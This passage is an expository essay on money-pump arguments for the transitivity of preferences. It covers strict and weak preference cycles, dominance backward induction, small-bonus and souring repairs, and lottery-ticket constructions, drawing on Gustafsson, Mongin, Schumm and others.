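Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. A candidate who refuses it is then still rational at the second offer. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. The candidate would then choose rationally at the third offer and take C. But they can foresee this at the second offer, and they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational. They must therefore take B. They can foresee this at the first offer, and they prefer A− to B, so refusing the first offer is irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

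The same proof fails for the repeated-offer pump. If refusing the first offer is rational there, the candidate ends up with B. To show that this is a mistake, we would need to know that accepting leads to A−. But accepting might be irrational, and then we can't assume the candidate would accept the other two offers. In the Upfront Money Pump, we don't need to predict what follows acceptance, because accepting gives the candidate A− immediately.

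Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the pump to cycles of any length. An agent with the cycle X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁ starts with X₁ and can first pay a small fee to keep it. If they refuse, they can swap X₁ for X₂, then for X₃, and so on up to Xₙ. The same reasoning leads them to pay immediately.

The loss can be much larger than $20 if, as with the stamp collector, the candidate's preferences stay the same however high the price. Suppose the candidate would always pay one cent more for each contract than for the next one in the cycle. The last offer is now C for one cent. The offer before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three, and so on back to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. At each step the candidate prefers the current offer to the next one, which is only a cent cheaper, so they accept the first and pay more than a million dollars to keep a contract they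 already had. The dean has over a hundred million other offers ready but never has to make them.

### Is it reasonable to pay?

Handing over the $20 may seem sensible, because the candidate can't keep A just by refusing the first offer. They know they would take B at the second. Several philosophers have concluded that A isn't available to them in the relevant sense. Gustafsson accepts that the choice is rational given the candidate's preferences, but says the money pump is an argument against those preferences, not the choice. The cycle in the preferences is the only reason the candidate can't count on keeping A.

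Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that people with cyclic preferences could protect themselves by self-regulation. This means avoiding, whenever possible, any option that might lead through permissible choices to a result they would not have picked from the full list. The candidate would never pick A− from a list that includes A, so they would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing is irrational, and also describes a pump that self-regulation cannot stop.

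We can set this second pump in the dean's office. A die roll will determine which contract the candidate gets, with an equal chance of each. If the candidate pays one fee now, the dean will leave the result alone. Otherwise, after the roll, the dean will offer C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C, for two fees. If the fees are small enough, the candidate will accept in every case. The three contracts are then still equally likely, but the candidate pays two fees, so paying one at the start is better. Self-regulation cannot rule out either course, because the candidate would have preferred the free roll to both.

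The weaker assumption about trust is useful beyond cyclic preferences. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026), Elga and Gustafsson consider people who prefer to bet on known odds. They would rather bet on drawing red from an urn they know is half red than bet on either color from an urn whose mix they don't know. Under fairly weak assumptions, such a person can now prefer X to Y while knowing that they will rank Y at least as high as X once they learn whether some proposition is true, whichever way it turns out.

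Suppose they have X less one small fee. They can pay a second fee now, or wait for the answer and then choose between what they have and Y. If they wait, they will choose Y. At present they prefer X less two fees to Y, so they pay again. As in the Upfront Money Pump, they face no further choices once they pay, and the argument does not assume that someone who has chosen irrationally will later choose rationally.

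### A pump that needs no predictions

Dougherty's argument avoids backward induction. In his example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. These preferences stay the same however much ice cream she has. She has one pint of each flavor, and a seller will offer her three trades: strawberry for her vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for her strawberry, then vanilla for her chocolate.

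The table shows what she ends up with in each case:

| What she does about the second and third trades | If she accepts the first | If she refuses the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only the second | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only the third | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
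| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting the first trade gives Jones one more pint of strawberry and one less of vanilla, for a fee she is willing to pay. She therefore prefers to accept it no matter what she does about the other two trades. The same is true of each of those trades. If she accepts all three, she ends up with the three pints she started with and less money. Seeing this in advance doesn't help, because she still prefers to accept each trade.

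The situation resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Brian Hedden uses the comparison to defend people who fall for money pumps, since we don't usually call the players irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. Jones wants the same things at every trade and knows what she has already done, so she should have no trouble coordinating with herself. If she still can't avoid the loss, the problem seems to lie in her preferences.

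Dougherty acknowledges two limits. First, the options must be things a person can have several of, and the preferences between them must not depend on how many the person already has. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone whose preferences run in a circle for single pints but become transitive once there are two or more in the freezer, or to the job candidate, who can take only one contract.

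The second limit is that Jones's choices must not causally affect one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and she would then refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough that her choices don't change her preferences and that she always bases her decisions on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice might still make her less rational later. She might then perversely refuse a trade because she prefers to accept it. Their own pump covers more kinds of options, but Jones's case has the advantage that she doesn't need to predict anything.

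### Offering everything at once

In 2013, Gustafsson argued that the series of trades is unnecessary. The dean could put all three contracts on the desk and tell the candidate to take one. Whichever contract the candidate chooses, they prefer another. Davidson and colleagues had made the same complaint about Mr. S. Planning ahead and refusing to trade don't help because no trades are offered.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs do not settle what someone should prefer when all three options are available. Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome, prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which would make him seem cultured. This breaks the rule that someone who chooses one option over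 another in one situation must never choose the other when both are available, but Levy thinks Maurice shows that the rule is mistaken.

One reply is that Maurice's preferences do not really form a cycle. Staying at home instead of going to Rome differs from staying at home instead of going to the mountains, because only the second is cowardly. Levy accepts that we can't redescribe every case this way, since no preferences would then count as cyclic, but argues that even someone with a real cycle may see an option differently when both of the others are on offer. They can then choose it, or something else, without regret.

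Piper (2014) objects in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a preference cycle can appear only in several choices over time, because someone who makes a single choice among three options takes the one they most prefer. This objection assumes that preferences are whatever a person's choices reveal. On Gustafsson's later account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. A person can have all three dispositions in a cycle before choosing anything, so Piper's objection has little force against that view.

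Levy's point is harder to answer, and it makes the single-choice argument weaker than the Upfront Money Pump. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate never has to rank three contracts at once, because each decision is between two once the later choices are predicted. Someone could still say that C looks different at the third offer because B was available at the second, but then an option that is no longer available would affect the choice between those that remain, which separability forbids.

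### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump relies on three main premises, in addition to the limited trust in one's own rationality:

- Separability holds, so the candidate considers only what they can still get.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
- If an agent strictly prefers one option to another, the preference survives some small cost.

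Separability is controversial because a person who sticks to a plan of refusing every offer will keep A. But Rabinowicz argued in *Money Pump with Foresight* that rationality does not require a person to stick to such a plan.

The second premise seems obvious, but it applies to the whole series of choices, while separability requires the candidate to consider only what lies ahead. Johanna Thoma has argued that money pumps therefore depend on two standards of success, doing well by the options one has now and doing well by the options one had at the start. Gustafsson sees no reason to reject either, because they never conflict for people whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory. If a person's preferences make the two standards conflict, that conflict may be what is wrong with the preferences. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks rationality requires meeting only the first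 standard.

The third premise guarantees that A− exists. It can fail when even the smallest coin is too high a price, so Gustafsson suggested charging a small chance of losing the coin instead. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small chances may not exist either, since someone has to produce them physically. Nobody could flip enough coins to produce a chance of one in some unimaginably large number.

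In practice, very small chances are easy to produce. The chance that thirty coin flips all land heads is about one in a billion, and a preference would have to be remarkably weak for that small a chance of losing one cent to outweigh it. The risk could also be of something other than losing money, such as a moment's delay.

The candidate also doesn't need to be willing to pay for every preference in the cycle. The Upfront Money Pump requires only that they would pay something to have A rather than B, because they never pay for B or C. If their preference for A over B is too weak for that, the dean can start them with B and charge them for keeping it, provided they would pay something to have B rather than C. Starting with C works in the same way. The candidate is safe only if they would pay nothing for any of the three preferences.

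Someone could have preferences like that if they used them only to break exact ties. For example, they might consider a job's prestige only when the money was exactly equal, so any fee would outweigh the prestige. Elga and Gustafsson set aside similar tie-breaking preferences in their argument, because people who have them behave just like some people who don't care about ambiguity at all. The forum post likewise concedes that its agent is "almost indistinguishable" from one who is indifferent among all three options. An agent with tie-breaking preferences would trade around the cycle for free any number of times but would never pay to do so, so a money pump cannot show that their preferences are irrational.

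## Does the pump still work when one of the preferences is an indifference?

The Upfront Money Pump works only on strict cycles, which make up two of the fourteen intransitive patterns over three options. The other twelve, of types PPI and PII, each contain at least one tie, and an exploiter can't count on someone to swap options they rank equally. Some defenders of the money-pump argument reply that it is bad enough if the agent could rationally accept the swap. Others add small sums of money to turn the ties into strict preferences.

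### Which offers can the agent turn down?

Suppose that each of the three coffee drinkers has cup A, with three lumps of sugar, and an exploiter offers them the same swaps as before: C (two lumps) for A, then B (one lump) for C, and finally A− for B. If the drinkers consider one offer at a time, their preferences settle the following:

| Offer | Strict cycle (cutting down on sugar) | PPI (doctor's limit of one lump) | PII (original drinker) |
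|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | must accept | may decline | may decline |
| B for C | must accept | must accept | may decline |
| A− for B | must accept | must accept | must accept |

The PPI drinker pays the fee if they happen to accept the first offer, and the PII drinker pays it if they happen to accept the first two. A drinker who tossed a coin whenever they were indifferent would pay half the time with PPI preferences and a quarter of the time with PII preferences. If the exploiter repeated each offer until this drinker accepted it, the drinker would almost certainly pay. But a drinker who keeps their current cup whenever they are indifferent never pays.

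The exploiter does a little better by starting the PPI drinker with cup C. The drinker strictly prefers B to C and A to B, so they pay a fee for each swap. They have then paid twice for a cup they rank equal to the one they started with. This is a bad deal, but the result isn't dominated, because cup A minus two fees is not simply a worse version of cup C. It becomes dominated only if the drinker then swaps A for C, which they may decline to do.

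### Is it enough that the agent may accept?

One reply is that it doesn't matter that some of the swaps are optional. Someone who ranks two cups equally has no objection to exchanging them, so their preferences don't prevent the loss. On this view, if the agent may rationally accept every trade and end up paying for nothing, that is enough to condemn the preferences.

The forum post *Money pumping* defines a money pump as any series of trades that returns the agent to where they started, where every trade is advantageous or indifferent to the agent and at least one is advantageous. The exploiter charges a fee for an advantageous trade. On this definition, an agent with complete preferences can be pumped exactly when their preferences are intransitive, because all three intransitive patterns have the form A ≻ B ≿ C ≿ A.

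The post also defines a strict pump, in which every trade is advantageous, and says that agents are immune to strict pumps if and only if their strict preferences are transitive. Transitive strict preferences do protect an agent from a strict pump, but they aren't necessary. An agent with PPI preferences has intransitive strict preferences but is also immune, because they have no strict cycle.

Counting every indifferent trade as accepted makes pumps match intransitivity neatly, but it assumes what is in dispute. Gustafsson points out that other requirements of rationality may forbid one of the swaps without conflicting with the agent's preferences. Indifference between A and C means only that the agent's preferences don't rule out exchanging them. A person can like two cafés equally and still have a good reason to avoid the one where they always buy an overpriced cake.

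Gustafsson holds that if someone with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of the choices must be irrational. According to the reply that permission is enough, the preferences are at fault because every choice was permissible. But if one of the choices was a mistake, the preferences may be rational.

### How foresight protects the coffee drinker

Ordinary backward induction requires a definite prediction of each later choice, which a tie doesn't provide. The drinker might take either cup. Gustafsson therefore uses a version that works with several possible results. A result of an option is "rationally allowed" if the agent could reach it by choosing that option and then making no irrational choices. According to dominance backward induction, it is irrational to choose X over Y if both of these conditions hold:

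- Every rationally allowed result of Y is at least as preferred as every rationally allowed result of X.
- Some rationally allowed result of X is less preferred than some rationally allowed result of Y.

In other words, the agent should not choose X if it might turn out worse than Y and could not turn out better.

In the simple pump, this rule can forbid a swap between two cups that the drinker ranks equally. The PII drinker knows they would exchange B for A− at the third offer. If they rank C and A− equally, they might also accept the second offer, so accepting the first could leave them with either C or A−. Keeping A is at least as good as getting C and better than getting A−, so they must refuse the first offer. If they strictly prefer C to A−, they would refuse the second offer, so they can safely accept the first and end up with C, having paid nothing.

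The Upfront Money Pump doesn't catch this drinker either. The drinker starts with A and can take A− or go on, then take B or go on, and finally take C or keep A. They reason as follows:

1. At the third offer, I rank C and A equally, so I might end up with either.
2. At the second offer, B is no better than C and worse than A, so I must go on.
3. At the first offer, A− is worse than A and presumably no better than C, so I must go on.

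The drinker ends up with A or C without paying, and they prefer no other cup to the one they get. We also have to assume that C is at least as good as A−, but this is a modest assumption because C ties with A, and A− is A with a fee.

The PPI drinker may pay the fee but doesn't have to. At the second offer, going on could lead to A, which they prefer to B, or to C, which they like less than B, so they may go on or not. At the first offer, going on could lead to A, which is better than A−, or to B, which is worse. Starting with another cup doesn't help the exploiter, because none of the three starting points forces either drinker to pay.

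### Paying the agent to accept

An agent who is indifferent between two options may decline to swap them, but the exploiter can offer a small payment for accepting. Gustafsson (2010) called this the small-bonus approach. The exploiter gives the PII drinker 10 cents to exchange A for C and another 10 cents to exchange C for B. The exploiter then charges 50 cents to exchange B for A, which leaves the drinker with the original cup and 30 cents less.

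For this to work, the drinker must have three strict preferences:

- C plus 10 cents over A.
- B plus 20 cents over C plus 10 cents.
- A less 30 cents over B plus 20 cents.

These form a strict cycle, since the drinker must also prefer A to A less 30 cents. (With PPI preferences, one bonus is enough because the drinker already prefers B to C.)

Foresight no longer protects the drinker. The exploiter can announce all the offers in advance. The drinker may first pay 30 cents to keep A. If they decline, they are offered B plus 20 cents, and if they decline that too, they choose between C plus 10 cents and A. At the last step they would take C plus 10 cents, and at the second they would take B plus 20 cents. They therefore pay the 30 cents at the start, and the exploiter never has to hand over a bonus.

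The repair relies on the premise that any bonus, however small, breaks a tie. If the drinker is indifferent between X and Y, they must strictly prefer X plus a coin to Y. The exploiter can therefore make the bonuses small enough that their total is less than the drinker will pay to have A instead of B. *Money pumping* relies on the same premise when it suggests offering "a tiny trinket at each indifferent deal" and recovering the trinkets later. The post allows that some "odd preference systems" may be exceptions.

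The premise is part of what the argument is supposed to prove. X plus a coin is better than X, and X ties with Y, so by the premise X plus a coin is better than Y. This is the strict-indifferent rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls PI-transitivity, applied to options that differ by a coin. PPI and PII are the patterns that violate this rule. Someone who doubts the rule in general has no obvious reason to accept it for coins.

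The traveller who is indifferent between Florida and California, with or without an extra dollar for California, shows that the doubt is reasonable. Let A be California plus $1, B be California and C be Florida. The exploiter must offer more than $1 to move the traveller from C to B, because the traveller is indifferent between Florida and California plus $1. But the traveller will pay less than $1 to go from B to A. The exploiter loses money on these two trades, even before counting any bonus for the first swap, from A to C.

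### Testing the bonus on the coffee scores

Luce's scores give the same result for the coffee drinker if money is measured on the same scale as sugar. Cup A scores 1.2, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0, and the drinker strictly prefers one option to another only if its score is more than 1 point higher. A bonus raises an option's score and a fee lowers it.

| Trade | What makes it strictly better for the drinker | Amount |
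|---|---|---|
| A for C plus a bonus | 0.6 + bonus > 1.2 + 1 | bonus above 1.6 |
| C for B plus a bonus | 0 + bonus > 0.6 + 1 | bonus above 1.6 |
| B for A less a fee | 1.2 − fee > 0 + 1 | fee below 0.2 |

The exploiter pays out more than 3.2 and gets back less than 0.2, so they lose more than 3. Changing the bonuses or adding more cups won't help, because every trade the drinker strictly prefers must raise the drinker's score by more than 1. When the drinker returns to their original cup, the whole increase must be in money, which came from the exploiter.

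But putting money on this scale makes the drinker indifferent to losing any sum worth 1 or less, so they rank cup A equal to cup A minus 0.9. This is strange, because people who can't taste one lump of sugar can usually still notice a small loss of money. A more realistic drinker might treat two cups as equal when they taste the same, and then choose the one that comes with more money. For that drinker, 10 cents breaks the tie, and the small-bonus approach works as long as they would pay more than 50 cents to have the sweet cup A instead of B.

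The coin-counting drinker is making the same mistake as Quinn's self-torturer, if it is a mistake. The drinker ignores small differences in taste but counts small differences in money, and the exploiter uses the money to lead them through a series of small changes in taste that they would notice if made all at once. The traveller, by contrast, notices every difference but finds the trips hard to weigh against each other.

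Whether a coin breaks a tie therefore depends on why the agent is indifferent. Mongin notes that psychologists often explain PII preferences by thresholds of perception, and that we might have to consider this explanation when judging whether the preferences are rational. The small-bonus approach supports that suggestion, because it can succeed against one person and fail against another who ranks the same three options in the same way.

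### Charging small fees on the tied options

Gustafsson also describes a version that uses sourings, an idea that goes back to a 1990 book by Edward McClennen. Its main premise mirrors the one about bonuses. If X ties with Y, and Y− is a soured version of Y that the agent likes less than Y, then the agent must prefer X to Y−. The souring makes Y worse, so it should break the tie in favour of X.

With PPI preferences, one souring is enough to produce a strict cycle. The drinker prefers A to B, so there is some soured version of A, A−, that they like less than A but still prefer to B. They are indifferent between C and A, so they must prefer C to A−. Since they already prefer B to C, their preferences form the cycle B ≻ C, C ≻ A−, A− ≻ B.

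PII preferences need two sourings. The coin-counting drinker can supply the amounts:

1. The drinker prefers A to B by enough that they also prefer A less 20 cents to B. This is A−.
2. C ties with A, so they prefer C to A−.
3. Some souring of C fits between C and A−. Let C− be C less 10 cents.
4. B ties with C, so they prefer B to C−.

The result is the strict cycle B ≻ C−, C− ≻ A−, A− ≻ B. To exploit it, someone gives the drinker cup B and announces three offers, to be made in order. The first is to pay 5 cents and keep B, the second is to exchange B for C and pay 10 cents, and the third is to exchange B for A and pay 20 cents. Declining an offer leads to the next, and a drinker who declines all three keeps B for free. At the third offer, they would take A for 20 cents because it is noticeably sweeter than B. At the second, they would take C for 10 cents because it tastes the same as A and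 costs less. At the first, they therefore pay 5 cents to keep B, which tastes the same as C and costs less.

The method also works on longer series. In Luce's row of 401 cups, the person is indifferent between neighbours but prefers the first cup to the last. An exploiter can break the 400 ties by making the last cup free and charging 1 cent for the one before it, 2 cents for the one before that, and so on up to $4 for the first. If any fee breaks a tie, the person prefers each cup to the neighbour that costs a cent more. The cycle is complete if they would still pay $4 to have the first cup instead of the last. If they wouldn't, the exploiter can use smaller price steps.

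Gustafsson notes that this argument against weak cycles does not need completeness, because it begins with strict preferences and indifferences that the agent already has. He also acknowledges that its main premise is a special case of transitivity, and that many of the usual counterexamples to transitivity also apply to the premise. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the trip to Boston costs $1. Insisting that this person must prefer the free trip to Austin once Boston costs $1 assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

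He answers that if such a person's indifference survives a small fee, it behaves like a preferential gap, and a variation of the Precaution Money Pump, his argument against gaps, applies to them. If a small fee does break the ties, the person has a strict cycle, so the defender of transitivity has an argument against both kinds of agent.

The drinker on Luce's scale avoids both arguments. No fee can place A− between A and B, because it would have to be above 1, or the drinker wouldn't mind paying it, and below 0.2, or they wouldn't be willing to pay it. The Precaution Money Pump requires A ≻ A− and A− ≻ A−−, where A−− is A− with a further fee, and an option that ties with all three. Luce's fourth axiom rules out this pattern.

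This is not a very attractive way to escape. The exploiter could ask this drinker for a sum worth 0.9 and offer nothing in return. The drinker would be indifferent between paying and refusing, so their preferences would give them no reason to refuse. The case shows that the two arguments together don't cover every possible agent with PII preferences, though the agent they miss doesn't care about losing small amounts of money.

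### A pump for PPI with a weaker premise

For PPI preferences, Gustafsson has an argument that requires only that adding a coin to one of two tied options doesn't make that option worse than the other. If X ~ Y and the agent prefers X+, a sweetened version of X, to X, then the agent must not prefer Y to X+. The agent may prefer X+ to Y or still be indifferent between them, so the coin doesn't have to break the tie.

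The traveller satisfies this premise. Adding a dollar to the California trip doesn't make them prefer it to Florida, but it doesn't make them prefer Florida either. It would be hard to defend someone who ranked the two trips equally and then chose Florida because California came with a dollar.

The Strict-Preference Money Pump also needs two small amounts of money. The drinker with the doctor's limit prefers A to B by some margin, so they prefer A less 20 cents (A−) to B. They also prefer B to C by some margin, so they prefer B to C plus 10 cents (C+). We can use smaller sums if these are too large. By the new premise, the drinker doesn't prefer A to C+, so by completeness they rank C+ at least as high as A.

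The drinker starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take B, or go on.
3. Take C+, or go on.
4. Take C, or keep A.

At the fourth offer, the drinker is indifferent and might do either, so turning down C+ at the third could leave them with A or C. C+ is at least as good as A and better than C, so dominance backward induction requires them to take C+. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C+, and they prefer B. The first is then a choice between A− and B, and they prefer A−, so they pay 20 cents for a cup they could have kept for free.

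In the Upfront Money Pump, the PPI drinker might refuse B in the hope of keeping A. Here, because of the third offer, they can see that they would take C+, which they like less than B, before the choice between A and C came up. As in the Upfront Money Pump, every choice they are required to make ends the trading, so the argument doesn't depend on them trusting themselves after an irrational choice.

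The third offer is the step most open to doubt. Someone who refuses C+ and then picks C ends up with the same cup they could have had along with 10 cents. Gustafsson argues that the mistake lies in refusing C+, since the fourth offer was a choice between two cups they rank equally. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person later does. Refusing C+ is therefore a mistake even for someone who goes on to keep A.

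But a drinker might know that they always keep what they have when indifferent, so they expect to keep A at the fourth offer. They prefer A to B and to A−, so they see no reason to accept the first or second offer. If C+ only ties with A, they can refuse the third offer too and end up with A without paying anything.

Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't assume anything about what the person expects to do. Knowing that they will keep A doesn't make it irrational for them to take C. He considers a rule under which people must follow their plans unless they prefer not to, and accepts that it would block dominance backward induction. However, the rule violates separability, and he doesn't see what would be irrational about departing from a plan when the person has no preference for sticking to it. This is a good objection to the claim that rationality requires people to keep what they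 have, but it is less convincing against a drinker who merely has that habit and correctly predicts that they will follow it.

### Why the same pump stops short of PII

The Strict-Preference Money Pump depends on the drinker preferring B to C+. With PII preferences, B only ties with C, so adding a coin to C may make it better than B. The coin-counting drinker would take C plus 10 cents at the third offer, because it tastes the same as A and comes with more money. They would refuse B at the second offer for the same reason, and refuse A less 20 cents at the first. They end up with C and 10 cents of the exploiter's money. Gustafsson concludes that this approach does not work for PII, so he needs the stronger premise about sourings.

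The traveller's case is different because adding a small sum to one option doesn't break their ties. Suppose they start with California plus $1 and are offered, in order, California plus 50 cents, California, Florida plus 10 cents, and Florida. At the third offer, Florida plus 10 cents is better than Florida and ties with California plus $1, so they must take it. At the second, California ties with Florida plus 10 cents, so they might take either. At the first, California plus 50 cents is better than California and ties with Florida plus 10 cents. Dominance backward induction therefore requires them to accept the first offer, which leaves them 50 cents worse off than when they started.

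So the pump can work on PII preferences when small bonuses don't break the ties, which is also when the souring argument fails. But the case against the traveller is weaker than the case against the PPI drinker. Going on at the first offer leads to a worse result only if the traveller then takes plain California at the second, and they are free to refuse it. If they know they would hold out for Florida plus 10 cents, they expect a result they rank level with California plus 50 cents, and they can reasonably doubt that they would gain anything by paying.

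## Can bundles or lotteries turn an indifference into a cycle?

Small payments break the coin-counting drinker's ties but not the traveller's. Another way to deal with ties is to put the unchanged options into larger packages, so that a single strict preference determines which package is better. The packages can form a strict cycle even when the options inside them do not. An exploiter can then use the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays at the start to keep what they already have.

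### Three boxes of ornaments

The philosopher George Schumm described packages of this kind in 1987, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had published an earlier version in 1977. In Schumm's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each box contains a red ball, a green ball and a blue ball. Within each colour, the person's preferences follow the PII pattern:

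| Colour | Box 1 and box 2 | Box 2 and box 3 | Box 3 and box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | R₁ ≻ R₂ | R₂ ~ R₃ | R₃ ~ R₁ |
| Green | G₁ ~ G₂ | G₂ ≻ G₃ | G₃ ~ G₁ |
| Blue | B₁ ~ B₂ | B₂ ~ B₃ | B₃ ≻ B₁ |
| Preferred box | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |

Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, and their green and blue balls tie, so the person prefers box 1. The person also prefers box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball. These strict preferences between boxes form a cycle, although the strict preferences between balls of any one colour do not.

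This reasoning assumes that the colours don't interact, so the person must prefer one box to another if it is at least as good in every colour and better in one. The assumption can fail if the balls have to look good together, since the nicest red ball might clash with the green one next to it.

It can also fail if small differences add up. Suppose that in each colour the best ball scores 1.2, the middle one 0.6 and the worst 0 on Luce's scale, where the person notices only differences greater than 1. Box 1 then leads box 2 by 1.2 in red but trails it by 0.6 in green and 0.6 in blue. The differences cancel out, and each of the three boxes totals 1.8. Someone who judged the boxes by their overall effect could reasonably rank them equally.

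Schumm concluded that nobody can plausibly give up the transitivity of indifference while keeping the transitivity of strict preference. Sven Ove Hansson objected in 1993, as Gustafsson did later, that the argument needs three separate intransitive patterns, one for each colour. The coffee drinker has only one, which concerns sugar. If the drinker's preferences about milk and cup size are transitive, no bundle of sugar, milk and cup size will produce a cycle in this way.

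We could try to turn one dimension into three by serving the drinker one cup a day for three days. One package would be A, B and C in that order, another B, C and A, and a third C, A and B. But all three packages contain the same cups, so a drinker who doesn't care about the order has an obvious reason to rank them equally.

### One cup and a roll of the die

In 2010, Gustafsson replaced the colours with states of the world. The coffee drinker now receives only one cup, and a die determines which. The exploiter has three tickets:

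| Ticket | State 1 (die shows 1 or 2) | State 2 (3 or 4) | State 3 (5 or 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | A | B | C |
| L₂ | B | C | A |
| L₃ | C | A | B |

The states must cover every possibility, and no two can occur together. Each must have a positive probability, and the drinker's choice of ticket must not affect which one occurs.

The drinker prefers A to B and is indifferent between C and either of the others. We can now compare the tickets one state at a time:

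| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ with L₂ | A ≻ B | B ~ C | C ~ A | L₁ ≻ L₂ |
| L₂ with L₃ | B ~ C | C ~ A | A ≻ B | L₂ ≻ L₃ |
| L₃ with L₁ | C ~ A | A ≻ B | B ~ C | L₃ ≻ L₁ |

In each row, the ticket named first has a better prize in one state and an equally good prize in the other two, so statewise dominance requires the drinker to prefer it. A single intransitive pattern among the cups is therefore enough to give the drinker a strict cycle of preferences over tickets, L₁ ≻ L₂ ≻ L₃ ≻ L₁.

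The exploiter gives the drinker L₁ and, before the die roll, runs the Upfront Money Pump with a 5-cent fee. If the drinker prefers L₁ less 5 cents to L₂, they pay at the start to keep L₁. Whatever the die shows, they have paid 5 cents for the cup they would have had for free.

The same tickets form the same cycle for the drinker with the doctor's limit, whose preferences are PPI: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C. In state 1, L₁ gives A and L₂ gives B, which is worse. In state 2, L₁ gives B and L₂ gives C, which is also worse. In state 3, L₁ gives C and L₂ gives A, which tie. The other two comparisons also contain two strict preferences and one tie, so each of the three has one more strict preference than the cycle requires.

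Drawing a single prize also removes one of the difficulties with the boxes. Two ornaments in a box can clash, or one can make up for the other, because the owner gets both. Here the drinker never gets both the cup for state 1 and the cup for state 2, so neither can affect how the other tastes.

### Why the traveller can't escape this way

The ticket argument is most useful against the traveller, whose ties remain after a small bonus is added, because it doesn't require breaking any ties. The table above applies unchanged with California plus $1 as A, California as B and Florida as C.

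The traveller will even pay the fee without our having to assume that strict preferences survive a small cost. Suppose the fee is 10 cents, and compare L₁ less 10 cents with L₂:

- In state 1, the traveller gets California plus 90 cents instead of California, which is better.
- In state 2, they get California less 10 cents instead of Florida. Ten cents is too little to settle that comparison, so the two tie.
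- In state 3, they get Florida less 10 cents instead of California plus $1, which also tie.

Statewise dominance therefore requires them to prefer L₁ to L₂ even after paying the fee. For the coin-counting drinker, however, a fee of 5 cents makes L₁ slightly worse than L₂ in states 2 and 3, so we have to assume that the better chance in state 1 is worth some small amount. But the small-bonus approach already worked against that drinker, so the two approaches complement each other.

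### Does statewise dominance assume transitivity?

The small-bonus approach assumed part of what it was meant to prove. Gustafsson argues that statewise dominance avoids this problem because the standard counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance. The traveller's indifference between trips, for instance, does not show someone reasonably refusing a ticket that is better in one state and no worse in any other.

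This is a fair answer to the charge of begging the question, because the premise and the conclusion don't depend on the same examples. Someone can be unsure whether indifference is transitive and still find each row of the comparison table convincing. This leaves open whether they should still accept dominance once they see that the three rows form a cycle.

Gustafsson acknowledges that defending transitivity with a dominance principle creates a problem for his defense of Independence. Under this axiom of expected utility theory, someone's preference between two prospects should not change when we mix the same chance of a third prospect into both. His argument for the version of Independence that expected utility theory needs relies on transitivity, so he may seem to have assumed part of Independence in order to prove it. He responds by rebutting the usual counterexamples to dominance without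 relying on transitivity. Breaking ties with small fees instead of dominance avoids the problem.

Mongin questions whether the exploiter can always write suitable tickets. He does not challenge the dominance principle in this setting, because the objections from game theory don't arise when the drinker faces only a die.

### A state the drinker considers impossible

Under statewise dominance, an advantage counts only if it occurs in a state with positive probability. Mongin points out that the exploiter cannot decide which states those are, because the relevant probabilities are the drinker's own. The exploiter may say that the die is fair, but the drinker may be certain that it is loaded and never shows 1 or 2.

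State 1 then has zero probability for the drinker, so L₁ loses its only advantage over L₂. The drinker still prefers L₂ to L₃ because of state 3, and L₃ to L₁ because of state 2, but these two preferences do not form a cycle.

Mongin describes what remains as a well-behaved ordering, but this is too generous. In the two states that can still occur, L₁ gives B and C, while L₂ gives C and A. The drinker ranks the prizes equally in both states, so a drinker who ignores impossible states should rank L₁ and L₂ equally. The preferences over tickets are then

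L₂ ≻ L₃, L₃ ≻ L₁, L₁ ~ L₂.

This is a PPI pattern, which is still intransitive. The exploiter can't use the Upfront Money Pump, but the Strict-Preference Money Pump was designed for PPI. So if one state has zero probability, the drinker moves from a pattern that is hard to pump to one that is easier to pump.

If the drinker rules out two of the three states, they know which cup each ticket will give them, so their original preferences over cups apply again. Ruling out only one state is not enough to stop the pump for someone whose preferences over cups are PPI, because each comparison had two states with a strict preference and at least one of them remains.

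More simply, the exploiter can use a different source of uncertainty. A drinker who distrusts this die may trust another one, or may be unsure about tomorrow's weather. Gustafsson needs only one possible case of exploitation, so the drinker only has to be someone who could be uncertain among three suitable possibilities. The argument doesn't require anyone to impose probabilities on the drinker, which Mongin is right to say nobody can do.

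### The climber who doesn't know how fit they will be

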